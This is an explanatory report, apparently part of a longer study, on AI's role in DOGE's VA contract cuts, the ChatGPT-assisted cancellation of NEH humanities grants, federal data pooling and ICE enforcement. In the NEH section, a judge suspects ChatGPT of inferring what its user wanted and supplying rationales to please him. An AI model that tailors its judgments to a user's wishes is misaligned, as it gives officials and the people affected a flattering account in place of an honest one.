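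In late March, with Musk's permission, he posted a version of the tool's code online, and contractors wrote to ask him how to avoid being cut or why they had been. The rest of the process was less open, and Congress spent months trying to get an accurate list of the cancelled contracts from VA.

### What the inspector general was asked about AI

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King requested the inspector general's review in June 2025. Blumenthal said he favored cutting waste but objected to using AI and keywords for "wholesale slashing". In their letter, on the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs website, the senators suggested that the review cover the instructions Lavingia had received, who approved his code, how he protected personal data, and whether any use of AI had broken the law. They also asked for the recipient and purpose of every contract that he had identified and VA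 had then terminated.

The review took until September 2026 and made no recommendations. VA said the review confirmed that the department had ended "hundreds of wasteful and duplicative contracts" and saved more than $1 billion. But the inspector general had not calculated savings. The $1.1 billion in the report is the full value of the terminated contracts, including money VA had already spent, and does not subtract the $10.6 million VA agreed to pay in settlements. Blumenthal said the report confirmed that VA had cancelled contracts recklessly.

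Military Times reports no finding about the AI tool. The comparison the senators asked for would be fairly easy, because the program recorded a number for each contract it could identify and the inspector general has a list of the 435 contracts that VA terminated. Adding the February list would show which of the flagged contracts VA had decided to cancel before the tool existed.

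## How was ChatGPT used to cancel humanities grants?

In March 2025, while Lavingia was working at VA, two other DOGE employees used ChatGPT to help choose grants to cancel at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). Congress created NEH in 1965 to support research, archives, museums and films on subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. By April 3, DOGE had ended more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million.

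Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven grantees sued. Their lawyers obtained the spreadsheets and questioned the people involved under oath, and on May 7, 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled in their favor. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) describes the cancellation process in detail. The opinion and the plaintiffs' filings provide enough information to estimate how many grants ChatGPT added to the list, which nobody has been able to do for the VA contracts.

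### How grants got onto the list

NEH staff began looking for grants to cut before DOGE arrived. Trump had told agencies to end funding for DEI, "environmental justice" and "gender ideology", so the staff went through the awards made since January 2021. They rated each one high, medium or low for its connection to these subjects, or "N/A" if they saw none.

The DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, were in their twenties and had never worked in government or run a grant program. Before they first met NEH's leaders on March 12, Fox had searched public descriptions of the agency's grants for words such as "tribal", "equality", "melting pot" and "gay". He called these words "Detection Codes" and sorted the grants he found into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He did not search for counterparts such as "white" or "heterosexual", according to the American Council of Learned Societies'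 *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026).

On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent the acting chairman, Michael McDonald, a list of 1,295 grants awarded during the Biden administration. About $322 million of the grant money was still unpaid, and Cavanaugh noted that the government could "presumably" claw it back. So a grant's award date counted against it from the start, regardless of the project's subject.

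NEH sent its staff's ratings the next day. Fox marked as DEI every grant that staff had rated high, medium or low. That left 1,162 grants rated N/A, and he asked ChatGPT for reasons to add some of them.

### The prompt and the answers

Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to respond factually in less than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes" or "No" followed by a brief explanation. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

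The words "at all" made the question very broad, since almost any project about people can be related to diversity somehow. Fox didn't define DEI and testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. The format made things worse because ChatGPT had to answer "yes" or "no" before giving a reason. A language model writes its reply one piece at a time, so the reason was likely to justify whichever answer it had just given.

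| Grant | Why ChatGPT linked it to DEI |
|---|---|
| Restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | It celebrates the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period |
| Digitizing recordings of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | It shares valuable cultural heritage |
| Publishing the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome | It contributes to understanding Roman history and law |
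| A documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction | The event affected Black civil rights |
| Discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences | It recognizes those veterans' contributions |

The first three are hard to fit under any definition of DEI. The last two are closer to what Fox had in mind. He testified that ChatGPT was right about the Colfax documentary because the film was "focused on a singular race".

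McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox wanted and supplied reasons to please him. Language models do tend to go along with their users, but ChatGPT answered "no" to about 400 of the descriptions. The prompt set a low bar for a "yes", which may be enough to explain the other answers.

Fox then combined the two sets of results in a spreadsheet, with columns headed "Yes/No DEI?" and "DEI Rationale". The rationale column contained either a note that NEH had identified DEI involvement or ChatGPT's explanation, copied word for word. The spreadsheet marked 1,057 grants as DEI. The government could not give the court any example of Fox reading ChatGPT's reason, disagreeing with it and sparing the grant.

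### How many grants ChatGPT added

The figure of 1,057 includes the grants that NEH's own staff had flagged, so it overstates ChatGPT's contribution. Neither the judge nor the plaintiffs give a separate figure for ChatGPT, but it is possible to estimate one.

Only ChatGPT flagged roughly 700 to 760 of the grants, depending on which figures are used. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, Fox and Cavanaugh later reviewed about 400 grants that neither staff nor ChatGPT had flagged. Subtracting those from the 1,162 grants that staff had rated N/A leaves about 760. McMahon reports that DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists to cancel and spared about 40. If those 40 were not among the 1,477, there were about 1,517 grants in all, and subtracting the 1,162 rated N/A means staff flagged about 355. Subtracting those 355 from the 1,057 leaves about 700 that only ChatGPT flagged.

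| Reason the grant was at risk | Approximate number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| NEH staff had linked it to DEI, environmental justice or gender ideology | 300–355 | DOGE cancelled them |
| Staff saw no link, but ChatGPT said yes | 700–760 | DOGE cancelled them |
| Neither had flagged it, but NEH awarded it under Biden | 400–460 | DOGE cancelled all but about 40 |

ChatGPT selected about half of the cancelled grants. It reported a connection to DEI in more than 60 percent of the grant descriptions where NEH staff had seen none.

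Fox's keyword search doesn't have its own row because no count of what it found has been published. Any grant it caught also belongs in one of the three rows. The search could have mattered only if it led Fox to cancel something he would otherwise have kept, and he kept very little.

### Who made the decision

The law gives the power to award NEH grants to the agency's chairperson, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. Expert panels review each application, and the chairperson normally has to wait for a recommendation from the National Council on the Humanities, a body of 26 private citizens, before deciding. NEH hardly ever cancelled a grant after awarding it. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only a couple of cases, in which the grantees had broken the terms of their grants.

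Cavanaugh testified that DOGE tried to act quickly so that government employees couldn't stall. On March 31, Fox wrote to McDonald that "we're getting pressure from the top". He said he and Cavanaugh would prefer McDonald to remain on their side, but asked McDonald to say if he was "no longer interested". Cavanaugh later admitted that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic.

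McDonald replied on April 1 that the grants his staff had rated N/A were "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI". He wrote that DOGE should let the funding continue where the rationale on the spreadsheet made clear that a project had no DEI component, but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. They let him propose a few grants to save, but none marked DEI, and only if the project concerned the American Revolution or if ending it would reflect badly on the administration.

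This rule gave ChatGPT's answers some independent effect on which grants survived. A grant had a small chance of being rescued if ChatGPT answered "no" and none if it answered "yes". The surviving grants were mostly archival projects, such as editions of the papers of George Washington, Thomas Jefferson and Albert Einstein.

Fox sent most of the notices on April 2, less than a month after he joined the government. He used a Microsoft account outside NEH's email system and put McDonald's name at the bottom. The American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) calculates that 97 percent of NEH's active grants were canceled within 22 days of DOGE's arrival.

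VA officials had defended their cancellations by pointing to human review. NEH had human review too, but the reviewers couldn't stop any of the cancellations. Its staff rated the grants, and its acting chairman, McDonald, objected to the list. McDonald didn't know that ChatGPT had written the rationales he was reading, and he testified that he didn't consider AI an appropriate way to pick grants for cancellation. When lawyers showed him examples of the rationales, he agreed that several made no sense.

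In court, the government said McDonald had made the final decision, and he testified that he "was the final decider". McMahon did not believe this, partly because of McDonald's email and partly because he couldn't explain why some grants were kept and others cancelled.

The administration also defended the cuts themselves. DOGE announced savings of $163 million and said future grants would be merit-based and go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes". Government lawyers argued that an elected administration may align federal programs with its goals and cut spending it considers wasteful.

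### Would the grants have survived without ChatGPT?

ChatGPT selected about half of the grants, but it didn't necessarily cause half of the cancellations. The best evidence is that Cavanaugh and Fox cancelled about nine in ten of the grants that both ChatGPT and the staff had cleared. They presumed that such a grant was wasteful unless it fitted the new administration's priorities.

If Fox had not used ChatGPT, the 700 to 760 grants it flagged might have gone into this last group. If about one in ten of them had survived, as in the rest of the group, DOGE would have spared about 70 more grants. On those assumptions, AI accounts for about 5 percent of the cancellations.

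Even this estimate could be too high. DOGE mainly spared the papers of famous men, and few of the projects that ChatGPT linked to DEI would have qualified. McDonald's list of rescued grants might also have stayed at about 40, however many he had to choose from.

The figure would be too low if ChatGPT's rationales gave Fox and Cavanaugh the confidence to go beyond the staff's list. Without them, DOGE might have canceled only the 300 or so grants that the staff had flagged, and not the nearly 1,200 others that the agency's own experts considered unrelated to DEI. In that case, ChatGPT was responsible for most of the cancellations. But Cavanaugh was already talking about clawing back money from 1,295 Biden-era grants on the first day, and DOGE went on to cancel hundreds for which it had no DEI rationale. McDonald testified that he understood the aim to be "a clean slate". People with that aim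 didn't need rationales like the one ChatGPT gave for linking a Roman law project to diversity.

ChatGPT didn't save enough time to change the outcome either. Reading all 1,162 short descriptions at a minute each would have taken about 19 hours. Fox and Cavanaugh could have split the work and finished in two days. They had three weeks, and Cavanaugh said much of the delay came from trying to get McDonald to agree to a plan. The plaintiffs filed the first of the two lawsuits on May 1, four weeks after the notices went out, so a few more days of reading wouldn't have given a court time to step in first.

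Fox also had a keyword list that included "diversity", "equity", "inclusion" and "indigenous". Adding "Black", "Jewish" and "women" would have caught many of the grants for which ChatGPT gave a reason based on race, religion or sex. The expanded list would probably have missed the Boston Pops grant, but DOGE could have cited the date of the award as a reason to cancel it.

ChatGPT did make it easier to disregard people who knew the subject. NEH's staff had judged that these projects had nothing to do with DEI, and a newcomer could now get a contrary opinion on each one without consulting another expert. Schneier and Sanders had warned that officials could steer a program by editing a prompt instead of persuading the staff. Fox could use a prompt to get the opinions, but this gave him no power to act on them. He and Cavanaugh still had to pressure and overrule the acting chairman, just as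 they did for the grants that ChatGPT had cleared.

### The National Science Foundation

Two weeks after the NEH cancellations, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the research at American universities, also began cancelling grants. It had cancelled more than a thousand by mid-May 2025. Press reports that spring described DOGE's involvement there too.

DOGE's involvement doesn't establish who chose the awards or how. Anyone looking for NSF grants to cut could have started from keywords. In October 2024, Senator Ted Cruz's Republican staff on the Senate Commerce Committee had used keywords to help compile a list of more than 3,400 NSF grants that they associated with DEI or left-wing politics. Early in 2025, NSF employees checked active grants against a list of terms to see which might conflict with Trump's orders.

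This shows that officials could list enough grants for cuts of this size without a language model. It doesn't prove that they used those lists for the final selection, or that nobody at NSF or DOGE consulted a chatbot. NEH offers a cleaner comparison, because the same two people there cancelled more than 350 grants after ChatGPT had found no connection to DEI.

### What the judge decided

McMahon found that the cancellations were unlawful on three separate grounds, and AI mattered to them in different degrees.

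The first was that DOGE had no authority over the grants. Congress gave the power to make awards to NEH's chairperson and made consequences for grantees depend on their failure to meet the grant's purposes. Trump had ordered DOGE's teams to advise agency heads, and government lawyers had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's role was "purely advisory". Fox and Cavanaugh had made the decisions themselves, so they had exceeded any power the law gave them. They would have lost on this point even if they had not used ChatGPT.

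McMahon based her free speech ruling on DOGE's reasons for cancelling the grants. She concluded that it had punished some grantees for views it associated with DEI and others for their perceived association with Biden. The government may promote its own message without paying for everyone else's, and its lawyers cited *Rust v. Sullivan*, a 1991 case in which the Supreme Court let the government bar federally funded family planning projects from treating abortion as a method of family planning. But Congress had written that restriction into law, whereas it had directed NEH to support work on the country's diverse heritage and to give "particular regard" to scholars and institutions that had traditionally been underrepresented. NEH grants also pay for the grantees' own speech, not the government's.

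The judge said the officials' motive mattered, whether or not they had understood the projects correctly. If DOGE cancelled a whaling exhibit because it believed the exhibit promoted DEI, it was still acting against a viewpoint. This reasoning applies even if ChatGPT's labels were often mistaken, and even if a history of Black newspapers has a subject but not necessarily a viewpoint.

ChatGPT's answers mattered most to the ruling on equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination by the government. Officials who classify people by race or religion must normally show that doing so is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. Fox's keywords already named several groups, and ChatGPT then produced hundreds of explanations based on the race, religion or sex of the people a project was about. For example, it flagged the discussions of Chinese American veterans but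 cleared a program for veterans in West Texas because the program "focuses on veterans". The government argued that it was pursuing merit and reducing waste. McMahon replied that the race of the people in a history project is not a measure of merit or waste, and that the cancellations would fail even under a much more lenient test.

ChatGPT may have helped the grantees win this part of the case. Someone crossing grants off a list doesn't usually write a reason beside each one, but Fox left hundreds of written reasons because the prompt asked for them. He then endorsed several of them under oath.

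The government first gave the grantees 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT or keywords. After the judge ordered it to search again, it handed over about 3,700 more. She had already blocked the cancellations temporarily in 2025 because she thought the free speech claim was likely to succeed, but she did not then think the grantees were likely to prove that DOGE had exceeded its authority. The testimony and emails about who was in charge changed her conclusion on that claim.

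### Blaming the tool

The government also argued that any sorting by viewpoint came from ChatGPT. Its lawyers said Fox had used the program only to bring out the context of each grant and to "inform" the DEI rationale. Fox described ChatGPT's answers as an "intermediary step".

This defense fails because Fox was responsible for the classifications whether ChatGPT's answers only informed his judgment or he accepted them without thinking. In the second case, he let a program classify the grants and then acted on the result for the government.

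McMahon also concluded from the facts that ChatGPT's classifications were the government's own for constitutional purposes, because DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and copied the answers into the list it acted on. She compared the opposing argument to a lawyer blaming ChatGPT for invented cases in a court filing. Courts have punished lawyers for such filings, and most of those lawyers have accepted that the mistake was theirs.

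Her decision doesn't bind other judges, but the reasoning would apply to any agency that adopts a model's answers as its own. An official can't avoid a rule against discrimination by asking a chatbot an open-ended question and choosing not to check how it answers. Fox testified that he had done nothing to make sure ChatGPT wouldn't apply the term DEI in a way that discriminated by race, and the judge counted this against the government.

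Salvaggio had predicted that officials would use AI to manufacture excuses, but in this case they offered the excuse only after somebody sued. During the cancellations, McDonald didn't know that DOGE had used ChatGPT, and the letters to grantees said that NEH was redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda". The letters also cited an order on shrinking the federal bureaucracy that, according to the American Council of Learned Societies, didn't mention NEH. DOGE apparently thought the president's priorities were a better public justification than ChatGPT's assessments.

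### After the ruling

The judge ordered the government to rescind the notices, tell every affected grantee about the decision and stop using the unlawful cancellations as a reason to spend the money elsewhere. She did not order it to pay anyone immediately. NEH can still run its programs under the law and the terms of each grant, but it can't end these grants again for the same reasons.

McMahon had to leave payment aside because the Tucker Act sends most contract claims for more than $10,000 against the federal government to a special court. The government argued that the whole case belonged there. In 2025 the Supreme Court had issued two emergency orders that supported similar arguments about education and health research grants. McMahon held that this case was different because the humanities grantees relied on the Constitution and the limits of DOGE's authority, and weren't asking her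 to enforce a contract. The special court can't hear free speech claims or issue the kind of order they wanted. This would be an obvious point for the government to challenge, since the justices disagreed about how to divide such cases between the special court and ordinary federal courts.

It is unclear whether the government has appealed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* lists the Authors Guild's suit as ongoing. NEH has begun restoring the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

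For some grantees, the money will come too late to undo the effects of the cancellations. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor at Penn State, said NEH had required her to take a year's leave to write a book about a temple theft, and DOGE cancelled her award four weeks before the leave began. Lee Jasperse, who teaches at the University of Chicago, lost a fellowship at the Massachusetts Historical Society because it depended on $30,000 from NEH.

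## Did pooling government records depend on AI?

Pooling government records mostly did not depend on AI. Where court records describe how agencies matched people in 2025, the agencies used decades-old database methods. Getting permission to see the government records was harder, and officials got it through presidential orders, new appointments and favorable readings of existing laws. AI could have helped where records didn't match cleanly or contained free text, and the pooled data may matter more for AI systems in later years.

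Trump issued his order on pooling records, the White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025), to remove barriers between agencies, reduce duplication and expose fraud. Shared records can plausibly expose fraud, since an agency often can't tell that someone is collecting the same benefit in another state without seeing that state's files. POGO, a group that monitors the government, objects that the order isn't about efficiency and that it helps deportation efforts while weakening privacy. The best-documented uses of shared records did concern immigration and voting, but most of the detail comes from lawsuits, and people rarely sue over routine fraud checks.

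### How officials join records

To join two sets of records, someone first needs an account that can read both. An administrator account can usually read everything in a system and often controls who else has access.

The computer must then match entries that belong to the same person. Suppose a tax table lists Maria Lopez with her Social Security number and address, and an immigration table lists her with the same number and an expired visa. The computer pairs the two entries by number. An analyst can then write a query, a short request in a database language, that returns the address of everyone whose visa has expired. An ordinary computer can do this for a million people in minutes.

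Without the number, records are harder to match because many people are called Maria Lopez, and the same Maria Lopez may appear in another table as Lopez Garcia. Since the 1960s, statisticians have had formulas for estimating which records belong to the same person, and machine learning can improve on them.

| Step | Ordinary method | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access | An official approves an account | Nothing |
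| Matching people | Compare names, birth dates and identity numbers | Better guesses when numbers are missing or names differ |
| Reading the records | Search fixed fields, such as visa status | Summaries of police reports, case notes and letters |
| Choosing whom to act on | Apply a fixed rule, such as any hit in a crime database | A score for how likely someone is to have broken a rule |

There seems to be no public evidence that agencies used AI for any of these steps in the 2025 exchanges that courts have examined. This does not cover the tools that immigration agents use on the pooled data.

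### How DOGE got access

On October 20, 2026, Judge Denise Cote in New York ruled that OPM had broken federal privacy law by giving DOGE staff access to records on tens of millions of current, former and prospective federal employees. MeriTalk's *Judge Rules OPM Violated Privacy Act by Giving DOGE Broad Access* reports that 20 people got into at least 14 systems in under seven weeks, nearly always with administrator privileges. Some of OPM's own database administrators temporarily lost their access.

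The government said DOGE needed the records to modernize OPM's technology, as Trump had ordered. Cote found nothing connecting that work to the personal data. A former OPM official testified that he had worked on modernization projects at two agencies without seeing such data, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. judge finds DOGE access to federal personnel data violated privacy law*. OPM had granted some access in case DOGE needed it later, even though it could approve new requests within minutes.

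OPM's own investigation found no evidence that DOGE staff had copied the plaintiffs' information out of its systems. Cote has not yet chosen a remedy. The workers want her to order the deletion of any extracted data, as FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026) reported.

Other courts have sided with the government. In 2025 an appeals court voted 2–1 not to block DOGE's access to data at OPM, the Treasury and the Education Department, according to TRT World's *US court allows Trump's DOGE to access sensitive data*. In March 2026 a judge rejected unions' challenge to DOGE's access to Treasury payment data, finding that they had not identified a "final agency action", the kind of decision that can be contested in court, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Defeats Unions’ Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data* (2026).

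At the Social Security Administration, DOGE's access to records depended on who was in charge rather than on better software. The Volokh Conspiracy's *DOGE, the Social Security Administration, and How Inferior Courts Should Treat* (2026) quotes an appeals court's account of a standoff in which career officials resigned and a new acting administrator gave DOGE the access it wanted.

A judge restricted DOGE's access to Social Security data, but the Supreme Court suspended her order in June 2025. In April 2026 the appeals court threw the order out without deciding whether the access was lawful, according to MeriTalk's *Appeals Court Clears DOGE Access to SSA Data, New Privacy Concerns Mount*. Law & Crime's *Unions notch discovery win in DOGE case* reported that the case is back with the original judge, who has let the unions seek evidence from the government.

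The unions may find a lot, because the government has already had to correct its earlier account. In January 2026 it admitted that DOGE staff had shared data through an unapproved outside server. One staff member had also signed an agreement with an advocacy group that wanted to analyze voter rolls and overturn election results, according to FedScoop's *DOGE likely violated order on Social Security data, court filing shows*.

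### Checking 1.3 million students against a crime database

In mid-March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began checking foreign students against the National Crime Information Center, a federal database of police records. Andre Watson, a senior official at ICE, a DHS agency, explained the process to a judge. His account, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025), confirms the figures in press reports.

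Between 10 and 20 federal employees, with help from contractors, ran just under 1.3 million students through the database in two to three weeks. They submitted the names in batches and got more than 16,000 hits. They narrowed these to just over 6,400 names by checking whether each student was the person in the police record, then sent the names to the State Department in spreadsheets. The State Department revoked more than 3,000 valid visas and found that the other students' visas had already expired. ICE then terminated thousands of records in SEVIS, the system the government and universities use to track foreign students.

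One batch of 735 names went to the State Department at 4:58 p.m. on April 1. The department replied at 3:35 p.m. the next day, asking DHS to terminate the SEVIS records of students without a valid visa and asking how to prioritize revoking the visas of the others. Fifteen minutes later, a DHS official told staff to terminate everyone's record.

Akshar Patel, whose lawsuit led to the hearing, was on that list because of a reckless driving citation. The case had been dismissed, and he had told the government about it at least twice. Watson said his staff had reviewed the hits case by case and sorted them by charge and outcome. The judge doubted that anyone had considered whether Patel should leave the country. The American Institute of Physics's *Visa and immigration policy* says it remains unclear whether either department's review spared anyone.

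The matching was accurate. The government later found only 23 students it had confused with someone else, about one in 280 of those on the list. Better matching software would have changed little. A language model could have read the police records and set aside the trivial cases, but so could the staff. At ten minutes per record, twenty people would have finished all 6,400 in seven working days.

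Computers did matter, since the same twenty people would have needed about 27 weeks to look up 1.3 million names by hand at one a minute. But Watson said the batches relied on existing capabilities, and he knew of no earlier check of students on this scale in his four years in the job. The new element was the instruction from DHS's leaders. AI appears to have played no part. Still, the episode looks much like the near-total enforcement that Rozenshtein expected AI to make possible, with a small staff pursuing thousands of people over matters as minor as a traffic citation.

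Michigan Public's *Minor infractions lead to big problems for international students* (2025) reported that by late April judges had ruled against the administration in dozens of cases, and that it restored the records, at least temporarily. The government's lawyer told the court that Patel had been in the country lawfully all along. He also conceded that "failure to maintain status", the reason entered in Patel's record, was not necessarily the right choice.

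### Tax records

In the summer of 2025, ICE asked the IRS for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people it suspected of being in the country illegally. The government relied on a section of the tax code that allows some disclosures for criminal investigations unrelated to tax.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), for most of the people it found, the IRS compared the name and taxpayer number from ICE with its own files and released the address if they matched. It gave ICE 47,289 addresses, less than 4 percent of what ICE had requested. Machine learning might have raised that number if some of the missing people were in the files under different spellings, but it would also have sent agents to more wrong addresses.

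By law, a request must include the taxpayer's address. The IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it wasn't a real ZIP code, according to The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*. The law also limits disclosure to officials personally working on the investigation, yet a single ICE employee received all the IRS's answers.

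In February 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington found the agreement between the two agencies probably lawful as written. In September it upheld an order against the procedure they had actually used, finding that it probably broke both the address rule and the limit on who may receive the information. The court also criticized the agencies for automating the review of millions of records without anyone checking individual cases. A short script could do such a review, so the criticism doesn't depend on AI. A judge in Massachusetts has barred ICE from using the addresses it already has, and the government has appealed.

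### Social Security records and voter rolls

DHS runs a program called SAVE, which since 1986 has checked the immigration status of people applying for benefits. In March 2025 Trump ordered DHS to let states check whether voters are citizens. Two months later the department connected SAVE to Social Security records and let states search for many people at once.

The Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) describes how states use SAVE to check voters' citizenship. A state uploads identifying details such as names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers. The Social Security Administration looks for a match and sends the result to DHS, and SAVE either confirms citizenship or returns a request for more information. If SAVE still can't confirm citizenship, the state has to ask the voter for proof.

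A correct match can still give the wrong result if the record is outdated. A Louisiana voter who belongs to one of the organizations that sued is a naturalized citizen, but her Social Security record doesn't show it. AI that matched records better would find the same outdated record.

The government relies on a 1996 law that bars restrictions on exchanging citizenship and immigration information with DHS. A judge nevertheless halted the expanded system in June 2026 for violating privacy law, according to Sneed's *Judge says Trump can't use Social Security data for voter roll purges* (2026). The D.C. Circuit kept her order in force in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), partly because the government had raised its main arguments too late. On September 25, the Supreme Court let the system run during the appeal, with three justices dissenting, and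 said the government would probably win.

### Health records

A July 2025 agreement gave DHS daily access to the personal data of all 77 million people enrolled in Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. The government said giving the data to ICE was consistent with federal law and advanced the administration's immigration priorities.

Twenty-two states sued. Since January 2026, the judge has let health officials share basic details, such as addresses, about people in the country illegally, calling this sharing "clearly authorized by law". He barred them from sharing sensitive medical information, or any data from those states on citizens and legal immigrants, according to The Independent's *After judge's ruling, HHS authorized to resume sharing some Medicaid data*.

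The states later accused the government of flouting those limits, and in April the government agreed to stop using their data for immigration enforcement until the judge clarified the limits (Adlin, *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*, 2026). In July, court filings revealed that Medicaid officials had improperly shared data about millions of people with ICE, which passed it to the data analytics company Palantir (Joffe-Block, *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*, 2026). Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that the judge has since told the two sides to agree on what his order covers.

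### Data for later AI systems

Some effects of pooling government records may come after 2025. Reichmann reports in *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms* that US Citizenship and Immigration Services now has a "data lake" of Social Security numbers, biometric data, and tax, employment and medical records. A data lake can store records in their original formats, so someone has to make sense of them before using them, which language models are good at. An official who can query the records in plain English no longer needs an analyst, who might question the purpose of the search.

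That would require the data, or permission to collect it again, to survive the lawsuits. Courts can order agencies to delete records, but they can't easily find every copy. The Social Security Administration can't tell whether the data DOGE put on the outside server is still there. A whistleblower has alleged that a former DOGE engineer planned to take Social Security data to a new employer on a thumb drive, according to FedScoop's *SSA sued by watchdog over nonresponses to DOGE-related FOIA requests*. If the Supreme Court keeps its reading of the 1996 law, agencies could rebuild the citizenship checks even after deleting all the records.

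Still, a use discovered in 2028 can't have caused officials to pool the records in 2025. AI could have contributed to that decision only if officials expected to use it on the data, and the reasons they gave were fraud, modernization, immigration and elections. If AI later makes the pooled records far more powerful, that gain will depend on both the records and the AI, and it should be counted in the year it happens.

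Later AI systems may make pooling records unnecessary. An AI agent with an account in each agency's system could look up the same person in all of them and combine the results. Someone would still have to approve the accounts.

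## How much did AI add to immigration enforcement?

In January 2026, ICE was arresting people inside the United States more than four times as often as in late 2024, and deporting them five times as often. Its officers were using several new AI tools by then. But ICE also had far more money, staff and detention space, and its leaders had dropped the rules on whom officers should leave alone.

### Arrests, detentions and deportations

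*One Year of Immigration Enforcement Under the Second Trump Administration* (Blair and Hausman, 2026) calculates these increases from individual records that ICE released after a lawsuit. Blair and Hausman have both worked with immigrants' rights groups, and they have published their data and code.

| Measure | January 2026 compared with the second half of 2024 |
|---|---|
| ICE arrests leading to detention | 4.4 times |
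| Transfers from jails and prisons | About 2 times |
| Street arrests | 11 times |
| Arrests of people without criminal convictions | 8.7 times |
| Deportations after an ICE arrest | 5 times |

A "street arrest" here means any arrest outside a jail or prison. That includes arrests in neighborhood raids, in immigration courts, and at routine check-ins at ICE offices.

Judging from these ratios, street arrests account for roughly three quarters of the growth. If 25 of every 100 arrests in late 2024 were street arrests, an elevenfold rise would bring them to 275. The other 75 would have to grow to 165 for the total to reach 440, so street arrests would make up 250 of the 340 additional arrests. People arrested in jails are already in custody and identified, so better software for finding and identifying people could have contributed mainly to street arrests.

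ICE's official totals show slower growth. CBS News' *ICE deportations and arrests hit record high* reports 271,484 deportations in fiscal year 2024, which ended that September, 442,640 in fiscal 2025 and 483,200 in fiscal 2026. The previous record was 409,849, in 2012. These totals include people caught at the border, where arrivals had dropped sharply before Trump took office, so they understate the increase in the rest of the country.

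The number of people in detention peaked at 70,766 on January 24, 2026, according to *ICE Quietly Arresting More People Than Ever According to Latest Data* (Kocher, 2026). By July 11 it had fallen to 65,765, even though ICE was making a record 1,474 arrests a day that month.

Nobody outside the government can fully check the official figures. DHS stopped publishing its monthly statistics when Trump returned to office. Researchers at Syracuse University found that formal removals made up only 63 percent of the deportations in July and August 2026, and the rest were people who agreed to leave. Some people who want more deportations also doubt the figures. KJZZ's *ICE reports record-high immigration arrests and deportations* (2026) quotes Scott Mechowski, a former ICE official now at the conservative Oversight Project, responding to the latest totals with "Show me the data".

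### Money, beds and rules

The July 2025 budget law gave ICE $75 billion on top of its regular funding. Of that, $45 billion was for detention and nearly $30 billion for arrests, transport, deportations and staff. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, ICE has tripled its budget since 2024 and more than doubled its officers and agents. The administration has also moved personnel from other law enforcement agencies to immigration work.

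Arrests grew about twice as fast as ICE's own staff. ICE's officers had outside help and arrests became easier, so AI isn't necessarily the reason for the difference. Under Biden, ICE often declined to take people from local jails if they didn't fit its priorities, for example because they had no serious conviction. The new administration dropped those priorities. Officers no longer had to look for particular people, and they could arrest someone who came to an ICE office for an appointment.

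Local police also did some of the work, under section 287(g) agreements that let trained officers enforce immigration law. Uno TV's *Deportaciones en 2026* reports that arrests under these agreements multiplied in the first seven months of 2026. Prison Policy Initiative's *New ICE arrest data show the power of state and local governments* found that arrests were concentrated in states that fully cooperate with ICE. The group, which campaigns against mass incarceration, credits state and local resistance with keeping the administration well short of its deportation goals. If software had replaced local police help, refusals to cooperate should have mattered less.

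ICE also needed space to hold the people it arrested until it could deport them. On an average day in late 2024, it held about 14,000 people who had been arrested in the interior. In January 2026, the average was about 57,000. New and reopened large facilities supplied less than a quarter of the extra space. ICE used more of the beds it already had access to, including many left empty by the drop in border arrivals.

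ICE also released far fewer detainees. In July 2025, it issued guidance that people who had entered the country without inspection could not get bond, however long they had lived there. In September, the Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Justice Department, made that reading binding on immigration judges. Among detainees with no conviction and no earlier deportation order, the share released within 60 days fell from 35 percent to 7 percent. Many apparently gave up on their cases, since voluntary departures and returns rose 28-fold. Blair and Hausman attribute most of this group's higher deportation rate to the drop in releases, which required a legal memo and a ruling but no new technology.

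Courts both helped and hindered enforcement. In September 2025 the Supreme Court suspended an order that had stopped agents around Los Angeles from detaining people based solely on factors such as apparent ethnicity, language, location and type of work. But federal judges ruled the no-bond policy illegal in hundreds of opinions. Court-ordered releases rose from 119 in October 2025 to 2,017 in May 2026, though with over 1,000 arrests a day, these releases slowed the system only slightly.

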